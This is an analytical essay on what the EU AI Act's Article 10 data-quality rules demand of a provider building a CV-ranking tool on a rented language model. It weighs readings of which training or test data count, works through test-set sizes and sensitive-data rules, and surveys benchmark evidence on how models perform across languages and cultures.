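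Article 10(4) applies only to the extent that the intended purpose requires. This suggests that a boundary between settings matters if crossing it changes how the tool should rank the same application, or if one side has many more applications of a kind that the tool handles badly. National borders often matter for recruitment because diplomas and employment law differ between countries. They can also be too coarse. Belgium has three official languages, and good results in Dutch and French could hide poor ones in German, which has far fewer speakers. Two countries with similar qualifications and similar test results might reasonably count as one setting.

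A hiring tool usually doesn't need a separate data set for each employer, as long as its data cover a wide enough range of jobs. Employers differ largely in what they want from applicants, and the tool receives that as input in the job description.

A company could therefore start with countries and divide further where test results or known differences give it reason to. Neither the Act nor the draft prescribes this approach, and a supervisory authority might want finer divisions for a tool that decides who gets an interview than for one that only suggests further candidates.

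### One country with applicants from fifty

Restricting the tool to Finland narrows where it is used, but the applicants may still come from all over the world. Under Article 10(3), the data must suit those applicants too.

Suppose that 15% of the applicants trained abroad, in fifty different countries. A test set of 2,000 applications with the same proportions would contain 300 from this group, an average of six per country. Six applications are too few to measure the tool's error rate for a country. If the tool misjudged 30% of applicants from one country, there would still be a 12% chance that it made no mistakes on the six in the test set.

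Collecting 250 applications from each country would require 12,500 in total, but the company may not need that many. Country of origin affects the ranking mainly through a few things in the CV, such as the language, the type of diploma and whether Finland recognises it. The company can group applicants by these characteristics and make sure each group is large enough to test. It would need to check that the grouping doesn't hide other problems, for instance with unfamiliar names.

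The company might instead limit the tool to applicants who trained in Finland, which would make the company's data easier to defend. An employer would then have to sort the CVs first and assess applicants who trained elsewhere by hand. If those applicants waited longer or got less attention, the employer could face a claim of indirect discrimination on grounds of ethnic origin, which EU law prohibits in recruitment.

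### Does a narrow purpose evade the rule?

This last case shows why critics might object to letting providers define the setting. A company with poor data can narrow its stated purpose until the data fit. It could offer the ranking tool only for applications in Finnish from people with Finnish diplomas, knowing that busy employers will run every application through it. The company would then meet the data requirement, but the tool would still rank a Swedish-speaking nurse too low.

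The reply is that stating a narrow purpose puts the limit in writing. The employer can read it before buying. Under Article 26 of the Act, a deployer of a high-risk system must follow the instructions for use, so an employer that goes beyond them can less easily blame the provider. The limit also reduces the provider's sales. In the invented figures used earlier, a tool for Finnish alone would leave a fifth of the applications to Finnish employers unranked.

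If a company's instructions exclude Swedish CVs but its sales staff demonstrate the tool on them, the draft's approach to marketing would count against the company. Splitting a product into parts that look harmless doesn't help, because the European Commission would assess parts that jointly influence a decision as one system. Authorities can demand corrections and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules. Article 9 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse, so it can't entirely ignore the possibility that customers will use the tool on Swedish CVs.

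The strength of this reply depends on the limit. An employer can tell whether a job is in Finland or a CV is in Finnish, and can act on that. But it can't act on a warning that the tool is unreliable for people with unusual careers, because it would have to judge every career before deciding whether to use the tool. Applicants will rarely see the instructions. A narrow purpose is a real restriction when the deployer can recognise the excluded cases and has another fair way to handle them. Otherwise the objection stands, and the provider has mostly moved the risk to someone else.

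### The same idea in US medical-device law

The United States has long regulated medical devices by their intended use. Under Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulations, intended use depends on the objective intent of those legally responsible for the device's labelling. Their statements, the device's design and the circumstances of its sale can all show this intent. An application for approval must also describe the patients the device is meant for. In draft guidance of January 2025 on devices that use AI, the FDA recommended that the data represent those patients. A manufacturer that seeks approval only for adults therefore needs evidence about adults, much as the software company needs data about Finnish hiring if it sells only in Finland.

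Under the FDA's rule, a product offered for general use is not presumed to be meant for medical use, so a general-purpose language model does not become a medical device merely because it can answer questions about symptoms. By contrast, a provider that says nothing about high-risk uses risks being treated under the Commission's draft as having intended all of them.

They also differ in what happens when a user goes beyond the stated purpose. American doctors may generally use a device off-label, on patients outside the approved group, without taking on the manufacturer's duties. But an employer that turns a general chatbot into a hiring tool takes on the provider's duties under Article 25(1).

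## Which data the requirement covers: training, fine-tuning or test data

Once the software company has named a use and a market, it knows which setting its data must suit, but not which data Article 10 covers. The ranking tool involves two sets of data: the pre-training data that the model developer gathered, and the past applications on which the company tests the tool. Fine-tuning, in which the company trains the model further on a smaller set of its own, would add a third. The third premise of the impossibility argument is that Article 10 covers the pre-training data. If that premise is false, the company is responsible only for data it holds.

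The text of the Act supports three readings of which data the rule covers. Under the first, it covers all the data that shaped the model, including pre-training data. Under the second, it covers the data the system provider uses to build and test its own product. Under the third, which is available only when the provider trains nothing, it covers test data alone. No court has had to choose between them because the high-risk rules don't apply yet.

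### The case for including pre-training data

Article 10(1) sets data standards for high-risk systems "which make use of techniques involving the training of AI models", but does not specify who must have done the training. A ranking tool that passes every CV to a trained model plausibly makes use of such techniques, whoever trained the model. Article 3(29) supports this reading because it defines training data as data used to train an AI system by "fitting its learnable parameters", and the tool's only learnable parameters are the model's.

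*AI Act for the Working Programmer* reaches the same conclusion using an invented product, AutoRa, which ranks applicants for a university course. AutoRa repeatedly asks a general-purpose model which of two applicants is better suited and combines the answers into a ranking for the admissions board. Its provider has fine-tuned the model on the board's decisions from the past five years. According to the paper, the provider must still ensure that the underlying model meets the high-risk requirements, and must examine the training data for biases likely to cause unlawful discrimination.

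The paper also describes it as doubtful that the provider can do this. It says pre-training data is likely to lack the necessary curation because there is so much of it, and developers are likely to disclose as little as they can. But it does not argue for narrowing the duty because of this difficulty. It argues that the Act would have failed to protect people to a high standard if lawmakers had limited providers' duties to the parts they build themselves. This is persuasive from an applicant's point of view, because a nurse in Tampere whom the tool ranks too low loses the same job whichever company's data caused the mistake.

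The main argument against reading Article 10 to cover pre-training data is that, under the Act, model developers owe system providers only general information about their training data. Providers would therefore have a duty to inspect the data without the means to do so. Lawmakers also clearly expected companies to build high-risk systems on general-purpose models, but this reading would rule out nearly all such systems.

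A defender could reply that the duty is difficult but possible to meet, because the company could choose a model whose developer publishes its training data, or negotiate access by contract. On this view, the rule would push the market towards more open models. That policy is coherent, but few developers of leading models publish their training data. It would also be odd for the lawmakers to have adopted such a policy without mentioning it.

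Even if the requirement covers pre-training data, this supports the impossibility argument less than it seems to, because Article 10(3) lets a provider meet its standards with several data sets combined. For example, a provider could combine pre-training data that contain plenty of Finnish but few CVs with a fine-tuning set of Finnish job applications. The pre-training data would then not have to represent Finnish hiring on their own.

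The combination clause covers only the qualities listed in paragraph 3, such as relevance and representativeness, and not the separate duty in Article 10(2)(f) to examine data for harmful biases. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* stresses this duty. A company that can't see the pre-training data can't examine them directly, even if the data it adds are good.

### The case for counting only what the provider adds

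Article 10(1) ends with the words "whenever such data sets are used". Supporters of the added-data reading can take this to mean data sets that the provider uses in developing its system. These would include the software company's test set and any fine-tuning set, but not the pre-training data, which the model developer used earlier to make a different product.

Under Recital 109 of the Act, a company that fine-tunes a general-purpose model takes on a model developer's duties only for the change it has made. This offers some support for limiting the company's data duties in the same way.

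But the phrase is weak evidence. It may mean only that some projects lack one of the three kinds of data, for instance because the developer never set aside a validation set. It also doesn't refer to who uses the data.

Another objection, a practical one, is that fine-tuning doesn't erase everything a model learned before. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* points out how hard it is to determine what a model has kept and what it has forgotten. If the rented model tends to underrate foreign diplomas, fine-tuning on 4,000 well-chosen Finnish applications might correct this, or might leave it unchanged if few of those applicants trained abroad. Good fine-tuning data are therefore weak evidence about the whole system unless someone also tests the fine-tuned model.

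### The case for counting only test data

Under Article 10(6), when a provider develops a high-risk system "not using techniques involving the training of AI models", the data rules apply only to test data. The software company in the example does no training itself. If that is enough for Article 10(6) to apply, the company's duties under Article 10 concern only the applications it uses to check the rankings.

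Punzi and colleagues' recruitment system involves no further training, so their checklist of compliance questions applies the duties in Article 10 to "testing data". They still expect the provider to justify its choice of design. They ask whether it assessed the data available for training or fine-tuning an alternative system, and whether it documented the decision.

The main difficulty is the wording of paragraph 6, which covers systems that don't use training techniques. A tool that relies on a trained model at every step doesn't easily fit that description. Logic-based systems, which the Act's definition of AI includes, fit it better. They draw conclusions from knowledge and rules that people have written down, so they have no training data, but a provider can still test them.

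If paragraph 6 covered only logic-based systems, though, it might cover very little. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* says it is hard to imagine a purely logic-based system that would count as AI under the Act, apart perhaps from some expert systems. The grammar is also ambiguous. The paragraph begins "For the development of", so "not using" could describe the company's development work, which involves no training, rather than the finished system.

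When lawmakers replaced paragraphs 1 and 6 in July 2026, they changed only the cross-references and left the matter unsettled. According to the European Commission's summary of Article 10, which is not legally binding, the requirements apply to all data sets used in high-risk systems, even without model training. This could mean that a rented model's training data count, or only that providers who train nothing must still have good test data, which paragraph 6 already requires.

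### What Article 42(1) adds

Under Article 42(1), a system "trained and tested on data reflecting" its setting of use is presumed to comply with Article 10(4), although an authority with contrary evidence could probably challenge this. Recital 122 also describes this presumption.

The word "trained" in Article 42(1) favours readings that include some training data. A company that only tests the tool on Finnish applications can't easily claim the presumption, because it has done no training on data from Finland. It could argue that the model developer did, since the pre-training data surely contained Finnish text, but it would have to show that this text reflected Finnish hiring. A company that fine-tunes on Finnish applications and tests on other Finnish applications has the most natural claim, so the article fits the added-data reading best.

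A provider without the presumption in Article 42(1) can still prove that it complies with Article 10(4) in another way. The presumption would have little purpose if providers could satisfy Article 10(4) only by training and testing on local data, because they would then have to prove the same thing with or without it. The presumption also doesn't cover Article 10(3), so a provider that qualifies for it must still show that its data are sufficiently representative.

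### The ranking tool under each reading

Suppose the company sells the tool only in Finland. It could use the rented model unchanged, or fine-tune it on 4,000 past job applications to Finnish employers.

| Reading | Data covered if the company trains nothing | Data covered if the company fine-tunes |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Pre-training and test data | Pre-training, fine-tuning and test data |
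| Added-data | Test data | Fine-tuning and test data |
| Test-data | Test data | Not available, because Article 10(6) no longer applies |

If the requirement covers pre-training data, the company has to ask the developer how much Finnish and Swedish text the data contain, where that text came from and what biases it has. Without answers, the company can't complete the examination that Article 10(2)(f) requires, and marketing the tool after 2 December 2027 would be a legal risk even if the tool ranked applicants perfectly.

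The other two readings give the same result when the company trains nothing. Under either one, it collects applications from Finnish employers, has recruiters judge them and compares their judgments with the tool's rankings. The dispute is therefore about whether a provider is responsible for data that another company used.

Under the two narrower readings, fine-tuning the model to suit Finnish hiring oddly creates more work for the company, which must also show that its 4,000 applications meet the data standards. A competitor that leaves the model unchanged avoids this work, but its tool might do worse in testing, so the rule doesn't always reward skipping fine-tuning.

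The third premise is unproven. The definition of training data and the Act's protective aim support it, but the separate rules for model developers and the limited information those developers must provide count against it. The narrower readings seem more likely to prevail because they give every provider a duty it can perform. A careful company would still record what it can learn about the pre-training data, in case a court disagrees.

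### What evidence a test set has to supply

If providers rely mainly on test data to meet the requirement, those data have to be good. Punzi and colleagues' toolkit gives an idea of what this involves. It is a checklist in which each item has between one and 22 questions. The provider must show that it satisfies every item, and the questions help its engineers and compliance staff collect the evidence.

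The questions on setting cover whether the test data reflect the region's languages, education system and job titles, and the difference between public and private recruitment. They also cover differences in how applicants present themselves, including how readily they promote themselves and whether they used AI to write their applications. A set of Finnish applications from 2019 would poorly reflect applicants' current use of AI.

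The company may also be making hidden assumptions, for example that similar qualifications from different countries are equivalent, or that the past recruiters' decisions in its test data were correct. If recruiters used to undervalue Swedish-speaking nurses and the company uses their old decisions as the right answers, a tool that repeats the prejudice will score well. New decisions from several recruiters who don't see the old ones would be safer, though they cost more.

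The toolkit also raises a problem with using AI to prepare the test data. Suppose the same model extracts diplomas from the CVs for both the tool and the test set, and omits some Swedish diploma titles. The recruiters would then judge incomplete applications, and the tool's results would match their judgments. Someone would have to compare the extracted information with the original CVs to find the error.

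To gather evidence about the tool's scores, the researchers suggest comparing results across groups, scoring simulated applicants who differ in selected characteristics, and removing items from a CV to see how the score changes. The last two methods work even if the company knows nothing about the model's training. One of the researchers' questions is whether the tests can identify biases from upstream data. Tests can therefore examine pre-training data indirectly, through their effects.

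Test data with enough people from each protected group to reveal differences in performance may not represent the groups in proportion to the applicant pool. The company can address both questions by sampling small groups heavily and reweighting the results, as in the earlier example with 250 Swedish applications.

Punzi and colleagues have not yet evaluated the toolkit with users in real recruitment, so it is unclear how much work the 488 questions involve or whether different teams would answer them consistently. The toolkit includes a question on whether the sample is large enough for statistically significant results in each group, but it gives no target size for a test set.

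### How many applications the company needs

A reasonable aim is to find out whether the tool misjudges one group more often than another. Suppose the true error rates are 10% for applications in Finnish and 15% for those in Swedish. The company wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference (the test's power) and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when the rates are equal (the significance level). The number of applications needed from each group is approximately

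n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard normal values for the chosen significance and power. With 10% and 15%, the result is 683, or about 680 per group.

The 250 applications per group used in earlier examples would be too few. They are enough for a rough estimate of one group's error rate, but a comparison of two groups of 250 would miss this difference about 60% of the time.

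If the company compares two groups in each country, the total grows with the number of countries. It also depends heavily on how small a difference the company wants to find.

| Error rates in the two groups | Applications per group | Total for 5 countries | Total for 27 countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | about 200 | about 2,000 | about 11,000 |
| 10% and 15% | about 680 | about 6,800 | about 37,000 |
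| 10% and 12% | about 3,800 | about 38,000 | about 207,000 |

If a recruiter needs ten minutes to judge each application, 6,800 applications take about 1,100 hours and 37,000 take more than 6,000. A second opinion on each would double the time. This is expensive for a small company but possible, and the company can reuse the judged applications when the model changes.

Finding the applications may be harder than judging them. In the invented figures used throughout, 10% of applications to Finnish employers are in Swedish, so collecting 680 of them as they arrive means going through about 6,800. Making many comparisons also raises the risk of a false alarm. Even if the tool treated both groups equally in all 27 countries, there would be a 75% chance that at least one comparison showed a significant difference. A strict correction that keeps this overall risk at 5% roughly doubles the sample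 needed, to about 1,360 per group and 73,000 in total.

These figures cover only one pair of groups per country. Adding age, sex, disability and foreign training creates more comparisons, though one application can count towards several of them. Article 10 does not set the thresholds, and the formula can't settle whether a company may overlook a difference of two percentage points, because that is a judgement about fairness.

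### Using sensitive data to detect bias

To compare groups, the company has to know which applicants belong to each. A CV shows the language it is written in and usually the applicant's schooling, but seldom their ethnic origin or any disability. Ethnic origin and health are among the "special categories" of personal data that EU law protects most strictly.

Article 4a of the AI Act allows providers of high-risk systems to process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. According to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, six conditions apply:

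- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot do the job effectively.
- The provider restricts re-use of the data and protects them with up-to-date security and privacy measures, such as replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, under confidentiality obligations, and the provider documents that access.
- No other party receives or can access the data.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
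- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

The ban on access by other parties could be a problem for the ranking tool, because the tool may send CVs to a model on another company's computers. The software company could keep a separate list of applicants' disabilities, send the CVs without it and match the scores to the list afterwards. That doesn't help if a CV itself mentions a disability. The software company could solve the problem by running the model on its own computers, but not every developer allows this.

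The first condition may often rule out real data. To test whether the tool penalises a disability, the company can take an invented CV, add one line about a disability and compare the scores. If this answers the question, real health data aren't strictly necessary. But invented CVs don't show how disability is related to other features of real careers, such as long breaks or part-time work, so real data could become necessary. The deletion rule is also a difficulty, since the company may want the same data again when the developer releases a new model.

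Unlike the permission it replaced, Article 4a also covers deployers of high-risk systems and the providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, on the same conditions. The reason, according to Recital 9 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), is that deployers' actions can also cause harmful bias, and such bias can arise in other systems and models too. The lawmakers made the permission available before the high-risk rules apply so that providers could prepare. In January 2026, according to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection authorities recommended keeping the test of strict necessity, and the final text keeps it.

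The extension has some bearing on the third premise. By allowing model developers to use sensitive data to look for bias in their models, the lawmakers recognised that models can be a source of bias, but Article 4a(2) expressly creates no obligation to look for it this way. This doesn't settle what the system provider must do, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that Article 10 already required someone to check every model's pre-training data.

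### The draft European standard on data quality

A harmonised standard, in draft as prEN 18284, could make many of these questions easier to answer. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, it is to contain guidance and requirements for creating and managing data sets, and to define metrics and methods for assessing their representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. It covers "any data", including training, validation and test data, for use with any AI technology.

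A scope this broad doesn't show which of the three readings is correct, because a standard can include methods for measuring how representative pre-training data is without making the system provider responsible for measuring it.

James Davenport of the University of Bath, who convenes the working group responsible for the draft, outlined the version of 25 June 2025 in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* (2025). It has sections on planning and governance, raw data, annotations (the labels people add to data), release, maintenance and the use of data sets in AI. The section on use emphasises the "semantic independence" of test data, which presumably means that test cases should differ from training cases in substance as well as in wording. Reformatting or translating a CV from the training data, for example, would not make it a new case.

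It is hard for a provider to establish that its test data are independent of the pre-training data when it can't see the pre-training data. If the software company tests the tool on CVs from a public website, the model may have been trained on those CVs, and the results could overstate how well the tool works. Applications that employers have never published are safer to test on. So even a company whose duties cover only test data has to consider what the model may have been trained on.

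The group is also preparing a standard on bias. Its outline separates methods that reduce bias in raw data from methods that reduce the impact of that bias. The second kind would suit a company that rents its model, because the company can't change the raw data but may be able to limit their effects. Neither draft was to cover the permission to use sensitive data. Davenport explained that this is a conditional permission, not a requirement, and that the committee lacked expertise and earlier work to draw on. He also asked how anyone could standardise the term "strictly necessary".

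The data standard still appears to be some way from completion. *Artificial Intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, gives the project's start date as 5 September 2024. It lists a planned document number but no date for a public enquiry, the stage at which national bodies and the public comment on a draft. The quality-management standard reached that stage on 30 October 2025, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286*.

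Much may depend on what the committee decides, but outsiders have limited insight into its work. In November 2026 Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudswoman, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### What tests can miss

Under the test-data reading, a good test set may meet the standards in Article 10(3) and 10(4) even if the tool performs badly on it. The poor result still matters under other provisions, including the duty in Article 10(2)(g) to mitigate biases and the accuracy requirement in Article 15. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction, placing representativeness among checks on data and the deployed system's behaviour among checks on the final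 product.

Tests also reveal only the failures that someone thought to check for. Suppose the tool misjudges 60% of applications from people who have spent years caring for a relative, but only 10% of the rest. If these carers make up 2% of applicants, they raise the overall error rate only from 10% to 11%. A sample of 683 applications would include about 14 carers, and the tool would misjudge about eight of them. Unless someone had labelled the carers as a group, those eight mistakes would be hard to pick out from the total of about 75.

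Rarer failures may not appear in the sample. If the tool makes errors on a certain combination of diploma and job title that occurs once in a thousand applications, a sample of 683 has about an even chance of containing no example. A larger sample would help, but the company can't anticipate every combination.

This is a good reason to want information about the training data, and supporters of the pre-training reading might take it as a reason to inspect the data as well. But inspection has the same weakness, because an inspector also needs some idea of what to look for. Information about pre-training is more useful for deciding what to test. If the developer discloses that its data contain little Swedish written in Finland, the company knows to test applications written in Finland Swedish early, and the test will show whether the tool ranks them worse.

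## How performance differs between languages, countries and cultures

The fourth premise of the impossibility argument is that no single training set serves every setting well. Whether this holds in practice depends on how existing models perform in different settings. Researchers usually test that performance with benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with agreed answers. Benchmarks work well for questions with one right answer, such as a chemical formula or the date of a battle, but are harder to use for values and opinions, because people disagree about these between and within countries.

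### Translated exam questions

MMLU, a widely used benchmark, consists of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Its compilers took the questions from English-language sources, and developers who want to compare languages often translate them. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) provides a version in 42 languages, including English. Professionals translated or corrected the questions for 14 languages, and native speakers in the research community corrected some of the machine translations for 11 more. The other 16 have only machine translations.

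The questions are the same in every language, so a lower score in one language points to weaker command of that language or a poor translation, not a harder exam. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives recent results for 14 languages, each as a percentage of the same model's score in English, and an earlier version gave similar figures for models from 2024 and 2025. The Haiku models in the table are the smallest and cheapest of their generation.

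| Language | Haiku 3.5 (older) | Opus 4 (older) | Haiku 5.5 | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 94.6% | 97.3% | 98.1% | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| German | 92.5% | 97.1% | 97.4% | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| Hindi | 80.1% | 96.7% | 96.6% | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| Swahili | 64.7% | 89.5% | 94.0% | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Yoruba | 46.1% | 78.9% | 87.0% | 96.3% | 98.5% |

The gaps have narrowed most for the languages that were furthest behind. Between Opus 4 and Opus 5.5, the shortfall in Yoruba fell from 21.1% to 3.7%, while in Portuguese it fell from 2.7% to 0.8%. The comparison is rough because Anthropic ran the two sets of tests differently and gave the newer models more room to reason before answering, but the change in test settings is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

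The small model, Haiku 5.5, still has a marked gap, and percentages of the English score understate it. If the model scored 90% in English (an invented figure), its Yoruba score would be 87.0% of that, or 78.3%. Its error rate would then be more than twice as high in Yoruba (21.7%) as in English (10%). Small models matter here because a system provider that processes hundreds of CVs a day has a reason to rent the cheapest model that seems good enough.

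Averages across languages are even less informative. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports only one result on this benchmark, an average accuracy of 94.0% over all 42 languages. A model that scored 95% in 41 languages and 53% in the last one would have the same average. The software company with customers in Porto and Tampere would find Portuguese and Swedish among the 42 languages, but not Finnish.

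### How translated tests carry American assumptions

Singh and colleagues also sampled 50 English questions from each subject, 2,850 in all, and had at least three people judge whether answering each one required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. They found that 28% did. Among the questions that concerned a single region, 84.9% concerned North America or Europe, and 73.9% of the questions on Western culture required knowledge of the United States.

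Translation preserves the benchmark's American content. In one of its 57 subjects, Moral Scenarios, the model must judge behaviour by US moral standards, so the Yoruba version tests whether a model knows what Americans consider wrong. A model could do very well on the whole benchmark in Yoruba while knowing little about Nigerian law, schools or hospitals. High scores on translated tests are good evidence that a model can read and reason in a language, but weak evidence that it knows about the places where people speak it.

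The choice of questions also affects how models rank. Singh and colleagues ranked 14 models on the whole sample, then on only the culturally neutral questions and on only those that required cultural knowledge. An average of 3.4 models per language changed rank on the neutral questions, compared with 5.7 on the cultural ones. If a buyer chooses a model for Finland by its rank on a translated test, the choice therefore depends partly on how much the model knows about America.

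Even neutral questions can fail in translation. *Global PIQA* (2025), a benchmark of everyday reasoning, includes a set of questions that its organisers wrote in English to be as free of local detail as possible. Native speakers who corrected the translations found that at least 25 of the languages and dialects have the same verb for "dissolve" and "melt", which spoiled a question about sugar. Ekpeye, a Nigerian language, has no words for north, south, east and west. The organisers dropped six questions from every language, and two more from Ekpeye alone.

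### Exam questions from 86 countries

The alternative to translation is to collect questions that people in each country wrote for their own purposes. Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) did this on the largest scale so far in *INCLUDE-2.0*, which builds on the 44-language test in *INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024). They worked with native speakers to gather more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages from school, university and professional certification exams, and from licensing tests such as driving tests. About 15,000 of the questions are about law and 13,000 are about medicine.

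The researchers then used GPT-5.5, a model from OpenAI, to sort the questions by the kind of knowledge they require. Some questions, such as those in mathematics, have the same answer everywhere. Others, such as what the voting age is, have answers that vary by country. The rest concern fixed facts about a place, and the researchers split these by whether the facts are documented in major English-language sources or mainly in local ones, as with folk customs or minor historical figures. Two people repeated the sorting on 100 questions, and GPT-5.5's labels matched theirs about 80% of the time.

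The table shows accuracy for some of the models on questions in their original language, averaged over languages. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%.

| Model | Same answer everywhere | Answer varies by country | Local fact, widely documented | Local fact, mainly in local sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.1% | 77.7% | 86.4% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 76.2% | 86.1% | 72.5% |
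| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.0% | 75.9% | 83.3% | 67.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 72.1% | 64.8% | 79.4% | 62.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 70.9% | 66.5% | 80.0% | 57.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.5% | 36.9% | 38.4% | 29.5% |

Every model did worse on facts from local sources than on widely documented ones. The average drop for the four commercial models was 14.5 percentage points. Their developers have since released newer models, which may do better, but the pattern held for weak and strong models alike. This pattern would also be expected if models learn facts mainly through repetition in their training data.

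Romanou and colleagues also asked the models each question in English translation, to separate not knowing a fact from having trouble with the language. The commercial models usually did worse in English. On facts from local sources, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 75.2% in the original language and 63.3% in English, so trouble reading the original language does not explain its weakness on those questions. Most of the open-weight models, which anyone can download, scored higher in English on region-specific questions, by up to 11 points. GPT-5.5 made the translations, and not all of them were checked, so translation errors may account for some of the lost accuracy in English.

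Romanou and colleagues found that 23 models together did no better than guessing, in either language, on 13.6% of questions about local facts. The share was 34.2% for Ghana and 30.0% for Nigeria. It was 16.3% for Finland, but that figure is based on 92 questions and has a standard error of nearly four percentage points, so Finland may be no different from the average. Most of the 23 models were small or medium-sized, so the strongest models may have answered some of these questions correctly.

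Scores varied widely by language. GPT-5.5 answered 94.8% of the Turkish questions and 90.5% of the Dutch ones correctly, while Gemini 3.5 Flash, the best model overall, scored 23.3% in Oromo, a major language of Ethiopia, which is no better than guessing. But Romanou and colleagues warn against comparing countries or languages by these scores, because each one's questions come from different exams, with different subjects and levels of difficulty. For example, the best score in Galician, a close relative of Portuguese, was only 31.7%, which seems more likely to reflect unusually hard or faulty questions than the models being weak in Galician.

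Comparing models on the same questions is safer. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored highest in 55 of the 91 languages. In each of the other 36, some other model scored higher, though the difference was statistically significant in only eight. A company that picks the model with the best global average will therefore often, but not always, get the best one for its market.

### Everyday knowledge

Exams cover what schools and licensing bodies think worth testing. Much of what people in a place know is more ordinary, and less of it reaches the web. *Global PIQA*'s main set therefore consists of questions about daily life. More than 350 researchers from over 65 countries wrote or checked them in their own languages. The set has 100 questions for each of 136 languages and dialects, and about 60% of them refer to local food, customs or other culturally specific things. Each question has two answer choices.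 The translated set described above has 103 questions with four choices each.

Some of the commercial models, which included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged over 90% on both sets. On the translated questions, however, the best model scored 68 points higher in its strongest language than in its weakest. No model exceeded 33% in Ekpeye or 37% in Idoma, both Nigerian languages.

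In Lingala, a major language of the two Congos, the best score was 92% on the translated questions but only 72% on the local ones. The true difference is probably larger, because guessing earns 25% when there are four answers and 50% when there are two. A common correction is

corrected score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance).

This calculation gives 89% for the translated questions and 44% for the local ones. For Plateau Malagasy, it turns 95% and 76% into 93% and 52%. So models that handle a language well can still do much worse on questions about its speakers' daily lives. The local figures are imprecise, since a score of 72% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 4.5 points. The local questions may also be harder in some languages than in others.

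Earlier benchmarks, now mainly of historical interest, found similar weaknesses. *BLEnD* (2024) covers everyday life in 16 countries and regions with 13 languages, and treats North and South Korea separately because they share a language but differ greatly in culture. Models did worst on places with little presence online. *CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) has 1,696 questions about 45 regions, on topics such as food and greetings, each checked by five people. People answered 92.4% correctly, while the leading models of the time scored between 28.7% and 61.5% on the harder version.

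Low scores on a new benchmark can also come from the way its makers chose the questions. According to OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025), 261 Indian experts wrote 2,278 questions about Indian culture in 12 languages. OpenAI kept only questions that most of its strongest models had failed to answer acceptably. A model that answers 80% of 10,000 questions correctly would score zero on a test made up of only the 2,000 it missed. IndQA is useful for tracking progress, as OpenAI intends, but its scores cannot show how often a model fails in India.

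The fourth premise is true of the models tested so far if "every setting" means every language and culture in the world. But *Global PIQA* lists ten languages in which the best model scored below 80% on at least one set, and none is an official language of the EU. There is little evidence of a serious language gap for a tool that reads applications in Portuguese.

Even when training data cover a European country well, they may not cover the people whose cases some high-risk systems handle. An asylum office in Brussels may receive statements in Lingala or Oromo, and a regional emergency line may take calls in languages that few local residents speak.

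### Questions whose answers depend on the country

An earlier example showed that a model can handle conflicting answers from two countries if its input indicates which country a question concerns. *INCLUDE-2.0* partly tests this, because the instructions to the model named the country each question came from. On questions whose answers vary by country, the three strongest models scored between 75.9% and 77.7%. On questions with the same answer everywhere, they scored only one to three points higher, between 77.0% and 81.1%.

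There is little sign that the strongest models confuse countries badly once the country is clear, but they still got almost a quarter of these questions wrong. An error could mean that the model had not learned Finland's rule, or that it had learned the rule but applied another country's. Romanou and colleagues excluded these questions when they looked for missing knowledge because they could not tell these two causes apart. GPT-5.4-mini was 6.6 points behind GPT-5.5 on universal questions but 11.4 points behind on country-specific ones, which suggests that using a cheaper model reduces accuracy most where local rules matter.

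Countries that share a language need separate attention. Romanou and colleagues measured how much better the models did on questions in Spanish than on the same questions in English. The gain was larger than average for questions from Costa Rica, Cuba and Bolivia, and smaller for those from Panama and Uruguay. They found no clear difference between Portugal and Brazil, but they had only 253 questions from Portugal and 176 from Brazil, so they could have missed a modest one. Anthropic's figures for Brazilian Portuguese are therefore reasonable evidence of how well its models handle the language used in Porto, but poor evidence of how well they handle Portuguese diplomas.

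Some exam questions concern disputed history, religion or politics, where a country may have no single right answer and the official one is one authority's view. A model is marked wrong if it instead gives the view of a minority in the same country. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that this scoring rewards the official position.

### Values and opinions

To test how well a model represents a population's opinions, researchers usually compare its answers with the spread of answers in that population. Durmus and colleagues established this approach in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023). Their data set, GlobalOpinionQA, consists of multiple-choice questions from two large international surveys, with the share of people in each country who chose each answer. They measured how close the probabilities a model gave to the answers came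 to each country's shares.

In one study, a model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Telling the model to answer as someone from a particular country moved its answers towards that country's, though it sometimes relied on stereotypes. Translating a question into another language did not reliably bring the answers closer to those of the people who speak it. In *Which Humans?* (2023), Atari and colleagues gave survey questions to OpenAI's models and found that the more a population's culture differed from that of the United States, the less the models' answers resembled that population's.

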